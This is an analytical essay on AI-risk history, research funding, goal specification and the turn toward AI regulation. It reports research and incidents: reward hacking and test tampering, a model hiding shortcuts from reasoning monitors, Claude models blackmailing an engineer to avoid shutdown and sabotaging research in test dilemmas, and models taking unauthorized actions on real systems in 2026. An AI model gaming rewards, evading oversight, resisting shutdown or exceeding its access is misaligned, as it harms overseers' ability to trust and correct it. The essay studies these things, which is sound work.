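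On the other hand, Musk was the most prominent technology donor and also one of the first to ask for regulation. A donor from outside the industry chose research too. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, whose money came originally from soap, gave £10 million for a new center in Cambridge to study the future of intelligence, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). That choice is limited evidence, because the trust exists to fund research and would hardly have paid for lobbying. It is more useful to compare one organization over time. The Future of Life Institute was built with technology money and now asks for laws, so industry money can't be enough to stop an organization from calling for regulation.

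Libertarianism is the hardest of the four explanations to test. Many people in the early community disliked government regulation, and most of them argued that restrictions on AI would fail, not that they would be wrong. But people who dislike a policy tend to notice quickly that it won't work, so we can't tell from the arguments alone whether politics influenced them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes evidence for and against this explanation. James Hughes, a left-leaning sociologist, wanted government agencies to regulate AI as they regulate other technologies, as we would expect if politics shaped people's views. But Posner proposed a board with the power to ban research, despite his enthusiasm for markets.

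Scott Alexander's "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, is a rare case of a libertarian weighing the question directly. He considers rules that would let only three big companies do advanced AI research, and make them do it slowly. He says that as "a sort-of-libertarian" he hates the idea, but that he would swallow his pride and go along with it if that was what it took. This suggests that politics was not the deciding factor for him, though one man's remark in 2022 is weak evidence about what others felt in 2008.

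### The fossil fuel community

What did decide it for Alexander was the value of having friends. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. This, he says, is how AI safety works. The people trying to make AI safe are friends with the people building it, and have helped to start and fund their companies. He wonders why the safety people don't fight the companies as environmentalists do, and finds several reasons:

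- A campaign of shame would mostly slow the companies that can feel shame. He thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they would lose their lead to companies like Facebook that cared less about safety.
- The friendly companies pay for good safety teams and give them access to the latest models. They might stop if the field turned against them.
- The field needs to recruit AI researchers, most of whom are neutral or mildly positive about safety. If it tried to stop their work, they might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.
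- Companies that trust the field might accept temporary safety measures, or help to draft a regulation.

Alexander thought laws might work, since regulation had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States. But he feared that regulating AI would stop the wrong people, and asked whether we would prefer superintelligence to come from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when he said so to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of alignment, and he conceded the point.

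Alexander's preference for OpenAI in 2040 depends on how hard it is to specify goals. He expects OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety methods researchers have by then, even at some expense. That is a good reason to want the careful company to win if the methods work at all. If they don't, it does no better than the careless one, and four more years of research would be worth more than a friendly winner. Alexander partly allows for this, saying that the dates are invented and that a thirty-year delay might give researchers time to find methods good enough to persuade even the skeptics. So the harder someone thinks it is to specify goals, the less they should be willing to give up for the alliance.

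Signs of the same concern appear well before Alexander wrote in 2022. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, it wrote that it wanted participating academics to feel that applying had been worth their time. It worried that talented applicants might lose interest in the subject if the institute turned them down. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's papers. AI Impacts remarked that organizations did little public outreach because they were all being careful not to present the subject in an unhelpful way.

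The wish to keep allies among AI researchers explains much less about the years before 2014, when the Singularity Institute had few such allies to lose and preferred research anyway. Its founding purpose suggests another reason. From 2000 to 2006 its official mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and it only later described its aim as reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. People who start an organization to build something are unlikely to ask for a ban on it. The institute's commitment to technical work may therefore have come before its diagnosis, or at least developed alongside it. If so, the diagnosis doesn't fully explain why the institute preferred research.

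### A ban on one kind of AI

The Future of Life Institute unintentionally ran something close to an experiment in 2015. That year it gave out research grants for AI safety and also worked with Russell, the computer scientist Toby Walsh and others on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. More than 22,000 people had signed the letter by the end of the year.

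The institute asked for research to address the difficulty of specifying goals but a ban to address autonomous weapons, even though its leaders, donors and political surroundings were the same in both cases. Its leaders were evidently willing to ask governments for bans, and they didn't need an existing industry to target, since most of the weapons they wanted to ban had not been built. The obvious difference is the diagnosis. An autonomous weapon is dangerous because somebody intends to use it to kill people, so a rule against using it addresses the danger directly, but such a rule would not help a well-meaning builder work out how to state a goal.

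However, AI researchers also supported the weapons ban. The signers included more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics and six past presidents of the field's main professional association. Few of them built weapons, so the ban would have barely affected their work. The institute could ask for it without losing allies, but it would have lost some by asking for a law that restricted the researchers' own work.

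Racing between developers helps separate the two explanations, because it is a danger that comes from people's conduct but that AI researchers would not want anyone to regulate. People in the field had written about it since at least 2011. If the diagnosis alone had decided what got funded, someone should have paid for a campaign for a rule against racing. Before 2018 no major donor seems to have done so, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to one of the competitors, whose creation, Alexander thinks, probably started a race with DeepMind. Open Philanthropy may have judged that a rule against racing was premature. Still, its choice is easier to understand as an attempt to stay on good terms with people who could help than as a result of believing that goals are hard to specify.

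## Has the diagnosis held up for machines that learn?

Donors could have been right about the danger even if their reasons for funding research were mixed. The best check on the diagnosis is whether it fits the learning machines that people have built since. A language model such as ChatGPT is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to behave like a helpful assistant, without ever writing a formula for what it should value.

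The diagnosis contains three claims that are easily confused. The first is that people find it hard to state what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. The second is that a capable system will exploit a badly stated objective. The third, and strongest, is that people can't give a machine human values. Few early writers made the third claim, since even Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI was possible. But the early writers did say that nobody knew how to build it, and most of the recent argument is about whether that is still true.

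### The boat that went in circles

The claim about exploitation is the easiest to test. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the program's reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

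This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. It is called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward, as it was here. The researchers had assumed that a high score meant racing well, as it does for most people who play. The mistake was harmless and obvious to anyone watching the boat.

Language models game their objectives in work that people rely on. Developers who train a model to write software often reward it when its code passes automatic tests, and the model can sometimes pass by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measured how far such habits spread, using invented tasks on which a model could succeed by cheating. Training a model on examples of cheating that did only minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating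 from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where cheating did serious harm. Training it only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where it had to evade oversight. The effect was stronger in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

Even without such training, Claude Sonnet 4.0 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and o4-mini (OpenAI) each cheated successfully on more than half of the tasks where cheating required both doing serious harm and evading oversight. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so we can't infer from these rates how often the models cheat in ordinary use. But the results are evidence against the hope that a model won't cheat when doing so would hurt somebody.

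### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to catch reward hacking. OpenAI's researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that a second model was much better at detecting it when given this reasoning than when given only the actions and results.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. Anca Dragan was one of the four Berkeley researchers who in 2016 proposed a robot that is unsure of its objective. In that training run, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

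Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run, so the model was probably cheating more while mentioning it less. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to mention hacking less.

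The town's budget program failed in the same way. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the objective also penalized the model for writing about them, so it could improve its score by writing about them less. The result also bears on Wiener's other condition for disaster, that people fail to notice a mistake in time, because the penalty discouraged the writing that would have helped them notice.

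The case is limited evidence because it was one small run, not part of any production model, and the misplaced penalty was an ordinary engineering mistake that a more careful builder might have avoided. Still, the mistake was easy to make, and anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It cares about what the reasoning contains, but deliberately leaves this out of the objective so that people can keep monitoring it.

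That may not help for long. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Jack Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, now treats this as a reason to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### A machine that knows what people mean

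The evidence on human values is harder to interpret. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, plainly recognized that a man who wants his mother out of a burning building also wants her alive. People began to ask whether MIRI's researchers should admit the problem was easier than they had thought.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they should. His argument was about what MIRI called value identification, which he took to mean getting an explicit function that can judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and the answers are usually sensible. Barnett concluded that value identification was turning out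 to be easier than MIRI had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had predicted machines would fail to understand people.

He had good evidence that MIRI once thought this was hard. Its 2017 research agenda called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Nate Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his talk about Mickey Mouse's broom, Soares said the critical work was designing a good way for the machine to learn values and making sure it then pursues what it has learned.

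Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 expected superintelligences to have trouble modeling reality accurately. In his side's view, the hard part was always making a machine care. Soares had similarly said that most of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", not choosing what to point it at. MIRI's researchers had a slogan for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care", from an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger. Barnett noticed that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and ignores only what they meant by it. The slogan therefore applies at least as much to a badly stated goal as to a machine that won't adopt a good one.

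Barnett seems right about the history. The early writers thought both steps were hard, and one has become easier. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that the two of them had not predicted that AI would get so good at language before it could match people in general science. This mistake mattered because the early case for difficulty relied heavily on the expectation that a machine would understand people only once it was too strong to correct, but GPT-4 understood people quite well while it was still easy to switch off.

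How much easier the step has become depends on the standard. Some of Barnett's critics replied that ordinary good sense isn't enough. A machine may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and her car has a flat tire, they argued, but finding a goal that stays good when a powerful machine pursues it as far as it can is much harder. Barnett answered that the machine in Yudkowsky's story about the burning building needed only to make the judgments its owner would make himself.

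He has a point about the story, but the critics have a better one about optimization. GPT-4 reliably judges the kinds of outcomes that people write about. But a system that searched for whatever outcome GPT-4 rated highest would also find outcomes it rated highly by mistake, and a strong search would tend to select them. GPT-4's ratings can therefore be a poor objective even if nearly all of them are right, for the same reason that the boat's score was a poor objective.

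### Did Bostrom expect programmers to write the values by hand?

Barnett thought the early argument about the complexity of human values showed only that a machine must learn them, and that this was little evidence of how hard it would be to align modern systems. A similar objection to *Superintelligence* is that Bostrom was worried about hand-written code, so machine learning has made the book obsolete.

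But the objection is wrong about what Bostrom recommended. He used the difficulty of defining happiness in code to argue against writing values by hand, and most of the methods he reviewed involve learning or selection. MIRI's agenda also proposed that machines learn values from training data.

Bostrom did assume, in part, that people would have to define a machine's goal formally. Value learning, one of the two methods he found promising, still needed a formal definition of what the machine should discover. Developers of language models never defined "what people want". They trained the models on a vast amount of human writing, and then with examples and rewards. Bostrom's doubt about reinforcement learning, that a machine may pursue the reward instead of what the reward stands for, has held up much better.

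Stating a goal has become easier for the people who use these systems. A parent can now tell an assistant that the child gets carsick, and it will probably suggest the flatter road without needing a setting for avoiding bends. Developers still face the old difficulty when they choose tests and graders, because they must decide what to reward across an enormous number of training tasks, most of which no person will ever read.

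### From stating the goal to instilling it

Even if a machine can learn what people mean, people still have to get it to act on that knowledge. Training adjusts a network's numbers so that it behaves in ways that score well, but several different goals can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior later, as in Yudkowsky's story of the molecular smiley faces. Researchers now often distinguish outer alignment, choosing a training objective that reflects what people want, from inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective.

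MIRI's agenda used human evolution to illustrate the difference between understanding a goal and adopting it. Natural selection favored people who enjoyed sex because sex led to children, but people who learn this do not decide that contraception is abhorrent. A machine might likewise understand what its training selected for without pursuing it.

By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their main explanation of the danger was that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike people's, no matter how its developers trained it.

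Experiments support part of this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave some models an extra stage of training on documents about how a model should behave, before the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models that then received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on, so the examples alone did not determine the values. But the experimenters chose the documents and used this method to make models behave substantially better, which shows that people can also influence what the examples leave undetermined.

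Reward hacking can also change a model's wider behavior. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid, language models that learned to hack the rewards on coding tasks began to misbehave in unrelated situations. This did not happen in a comparison run where the researchers penalized the hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments. A flaw in the stated objective can therefore do harm beyond the task on which the model exploits it, so the two halves of the problem are less separate than their names suggest.

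The restated problem passes the careful-builder test at least as easily as the original one. In the original account, a builder would have been safe if she had somehow written a perfect objective that included water, the child's comfort and everything else that mattered. The restated problem is that her machine might still pursue something else.

It is also weaker than the original argument in one respect, because it assumes that the machine acquires a new motive that nobody chose. That motive comes from training, which makes it less mysterious than the spontaneous hatred of people in films about machines that rebel, but someone still has to show that it is likely to arise.

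### How far does good training carry?

The restated problem makes it urgent to know whether a model trained to behave well in some situations will also behave well in others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would generalize. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that learned from a company's emails that an engineer was about to shut it down might threaten to reveal his affair. The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, measuring how often the models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

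The researchers first looked for the cause of Claude's behavior. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, and concluded that this was not the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which hadn't prepared it for situations where it could send emails and use other tools. They think it took the dilemma for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This doesn't quite fit either version of the diagnosis, since nobody had stated a bad objective and the model need not have had a settled goal of its own.

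The researchers compared the obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas, with less direct methods. The amounts of training text are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
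| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the training for the last row, the model saw only people asking for advice, never an AI facing a dilemma, yet it improved as much as it did with 28 times as much directly relevant text. It also did better on a separate, broader audit, where the models trained on close copies of the test did not improve much. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehavior went back up to 19 percent.

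Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped. It reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic researchers also tried choosing the training examples with an existing preference model, a network that scores answers by how good people would find them. This worked even worse than the plain examples, probably because the preference model couldn't reliably identify good behavior in that kind of situation. The result bears on Barnett's argument because the preference model was roughly the sort of learned judge of human values that Barnett had in mind, and it failed in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

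Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both judgments come from Anthropic, so a difference in loyalties doesn't explain why they differ. They also conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues too found that the most direct kind of training carried over badly, and they had to try many variants before they found training that carried over well. Lindsey was describing what usually happens and drew on more recent and more capable models, but gave a general judgment rather than a controlled comparison.

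Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly on small and medium-sized models and can't rule out dangerous situations that their tests miss. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged this. To prevent that, developers would have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution, which is again a problem of specifying goals.

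Good scores can also mislead. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the network's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained on imitations of the test dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

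The prospects look best for failures that people can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, and they also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is progress on instilling goals, but each of the ten problems came with a benchmark, so the result does not show that agents can fix failures nobody has thought to measure.

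### Could anything count against the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the restated theory. The three have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares support a claim about existing training methods with parables instead of experiments. They argue that if the theory predicts only what a superintelligence will do, nothing people observe today can refute it.

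Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, including Claude's blackmail, its cheating on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". They think this is how machines with alien drives would behave. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors. The work on Claude's dilemmas partly supports this reply, since it traced the blackmail to stories people had written. But one reader of the essay pointed out that even a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness might be dangerous.

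Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every number in a neural network. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely think so too. This is a good objection to inferring from evolution alone that training must fail, but it doesn't show that training will succeed, because children also learn things that nobody meant to teach them, such as which rules their parents don't enforce.

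Defenders of the theory answer that it does make predictions, and that its supporters expected general, goal-directed AI within their lifetimes when most people did not. They argue that the theory looks untestable only when compared with a rival that predicts the same machines but a good outcome, and that the rival is just as untestable. One defender imagines people in a burning house. The prediction that the fire will grow could fail, but it can't settle an argument with someone who also expects the fire to grow but thinks it will spare everyone. Critics answer that a theory compatible with every observation is unfalsifiable, whatever its rivals predict.

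The debate would be clearer if both sides said which of two claims they mean. The first is that systems exploit badly stated objectives. This could easily have proved false, because models trained on flawed rewards might have done what their designers intended anyway. Often they didn't, and Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The second claim is that developers can't predict or shape a trained system's values. It is also testable, and the evidence is mixed. If good training reliably carried over to very different situations, that would count against the claim, and some of the results on Claude do count against it.

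The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is much harder to test in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that solutions must work on the first try once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, so success with weaker systems proves little. Barnett and colleagues don't expect such a sharp threshold. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. They expect a long middle period in which people find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is the old dispute about the speed of AI progress, and experiments on today's models can't settle it.

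### What survives

The claim about exploitation has held up best, and the evidence for it is now far better than what the early writers had. The belief that nobody could get human values into a usable form has held up worst, because machines learned a good working knowledge of those values from ordinary writing, earlier and more easily than MIRI expected. It is still unsettled whether developers can make a machine act on that knowledge in every situation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

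The claim that specifying goals is intrinsically difficult still holds in a weaker form. Careful developers can now test a model, notice some of its faults and train it again, which would not have been possible with Wiener's war machine. But they can't yet tell from a good test result whether they have changed the model's goals or only its behavior in the situations they tested.

Four incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to separate this problem from ordinary carelessness. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a misconfigured test left them connected to the internet. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took several unauthorized actions. In every case the testers deliberately ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment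 and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Better security would have kept three of the tests off the internet, but it would not have changed the models' willingness to take harmful actions.

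## Why has blame moved toward companies, and did the diagnosis change?

Early writers on AI risk mostly imagined companies as well-meaning builders who might make a fatal mistake. By November 2026, California was suing one AI company, and a group of nonprofits had asked a court to stop five. Critics outside the field had blamed the companies for years. Many people in the field had also come to want laws, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their minds about where the danger comes from.

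### The company as an optimizer

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the story of the runaway optimizer to criticize the people who told it. He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies pursued growth single-mindedly and ignored the damage. He wrote that the strawberry machine lacks insight, meaning the ability to consider whether its plan is a good idea. The people who run a corporation presumably have that ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

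When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang thought society had done nothing to align the goals of companies like Facebook and Amazon with the public good, so he found it ironic that technologists hoped to align machines. He suspected they found friendly AI "more fun to think about than the problem of industry regulation".

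Scott Alexander accepted half of Ted Chiang's argument in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligences are both optimizers that can know what people value and still not act on it. Everyone at Facebook knows that offline friendships matter, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he rejected the conclusion that the fear of AI is a fantasy. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, but nobody infers that there will never be a fusion power plant. He also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and that technology billionaires took it up later, so it can hardly have begun as a projection of the billionaires' own characters. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), by an economist who admired Chiang's fiction, dismissed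 his essay as "an incoherent mess".

Alexander is right about the inference. Chiang suggests that a superintelligence could just as well be a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that such a machine would have reason to turn people's atoms into more of its own brain, so that it could prove better theorems. Chiang also thinks a superintelligence should realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, but by the orthogonality thesis, it could realize this and still keep planting them.

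However, several readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism. One argued that companies seeking profit are the most likely to build a very powerful AI, so making companies behave better is part of making AI safe. This seems the best use of the comparison. The town planners left out water by mistake, but a company may leave something out because including it would be expensive. Wiener noticed such convenient omissions in 1964. Research can help planners who don't know what is missing, but a company that does know needs a reason to include it, such as the threat of a fine.

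Another reader objected that every economic system creates bad incentives, so singling out corporations is motivated reasoning. This is a fair reply to someone who blames capitalism, but not to someone who wants to regulate the companies building AI. A more serious problem with the comparison is that governments are stronger than corporations and can correct them, whereas the early writers feared a machine that nobody could correct.

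### Whose safety?

After ChatGPT appeared, governments began to pay for safety research too. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a task force on advanced AI and planned an international summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected that the prevailing technical agenda was too narrow. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks within the larger systems of people and technology it belongs to.

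Before the summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar case in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They argued that narrow technical expertise has failed before. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in car crashes at much higher rates. Designers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, did not make sure the devices were accurate on dark skin, and during the COVID pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels. Vallor and Luger asked which technical expert could say whose values an AI should follow, or how much harm counts as significant.

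Their examples fit the original diagnosis, perhaps better than they intended. In each case, competent people optimized a measure of safety that left somebody out. The people left out were unlike those the designers had in mind, so the omissions weren't random. If so, a careful builder has to consult a wide range of people as well as check the code, and choosing experts better would prevent some failures that look like intrinsic difficulties. That would not help when nobody has thought of a variable, or when a machine fails to adopt the goal its builders chose.

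The early writers had also asked whose values should count, but Yudkowsky thought the question could wait until someone had solved the technical problem. That position was easier to defend when nobody had built a machine that could be given values. Companies now choose values for systems that a great many people use, and their choices affect those people whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

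None of these four critics wanted to abandon technical work. Lazar helped organize a workshop in November 2023 that brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability and ethics. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that he called for combining deep technical work with an equally robust social side. Some people opposed any such merger. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, argued in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that preventing extinction is obviously different from making generated pictures more diverse. He's right that the problems are different, but a company that skips tests to save money could cause either one.

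### Critics of the whole project

Other critics thought the fear of superintelligence itself served the companies. The acronym in the title of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build general AI to these movements, and the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability, while their products harm marginalized groups and concentrate power.

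An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and many people fear badly stated goals without belonging to any of the seven movements. But Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, close to the early writers' own, that the difficulty is intrinsic. Engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what conditions it has to work in. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should not build such a system and should instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test against their purpose.

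Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried to examine the literature on existential risk more systematically. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 188 publications and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with AI and existential risk. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They found many speculative claims and many comparisons between machines and human minds, but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of big technology companies. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build and use AI now.

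This supports the suspicion that writers on AI risk neglected companies, but the sample is odd for testing it. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They therefore left out *Superintelligence*, nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote, and the 2013 model of racing teams, which began as a technical report. Their account of the politics is also doubtful. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, but Andreessen has publicly ridiculed that agenda.

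### Insiders consider slowing down

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was puzzled that people who expected AI to kill everyone had given so little thought to not building it. She imagined a conversation in which they spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine and then give up. When someone proposes stopping the dangerous machine instead, they answer that coordinating so many people would be unrealistic. Her argument counters Yudkowsky's 2008 preference for strategies that need only one group, because it compares the difficulty of politics with the difficulty of the research.

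Grace also listed technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite their value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. In several of these cases, ordinary regulation, professional norms and public distaste were enough, without a world government. The comparison is imperfect, since few of those technologies promised their developers as much money or military power as AI does, but it does show that "people will always build it" is too simple. Grace did not claim that goals were easier to specify than the field had thought, and her argument did not depend on developers being malicious. Someone who builds a machine that will probably kill him is making a mistake, so other people may be able to talk him out of it.

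Three months later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The institute's 2015 letter had described an opportunity for research, but this one described labs "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

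That description combines two diagnoses. The race is a problem of conduct, and the inability to control the result is the old technical problem. The signers needed both to justify a pause, because a race would be much less alarming if developers could already control their systems, and without a race developers might wait without being asked. The letter also called for more public money for safety research, so it kept the earlier remedy and added restriction.

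Some people in the field then tried to write duties for companies into law. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, helped draft a California bill, SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues say it would have required safety testing, created an oversight board and made big technology companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues also report the criticism that such bills draw attention from present harms to speculative threats. But a duty to test models before release could reduce both the threats and the harms, depending on what the tests cover.

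MIRI changed its priorities more openly than any other organization. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems much better. Bourgon said MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The institute most closely associated with the technical diagnosis turned to policy because it believed the technical problem was even harder than it had hoped, not because it had concluded that companies were the real problem.

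### A treaty without a culprit

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, gives the fullest version of this position. He published it in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Much of the essay argues that attacks on AI companies are useless as well as wrong. The argument for a treaty has these steps:

1. Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so the systems do things that no human decided on.
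2. Methods that control weaker systems would probably fail in unexpected ways on a system much smarter than people, and its builders may not get a second try.
3. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere.
4. Stopping one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI is heading, because others would take over the work.
5. Therefore only a rule that binds every developer in every country could prevent extinction.

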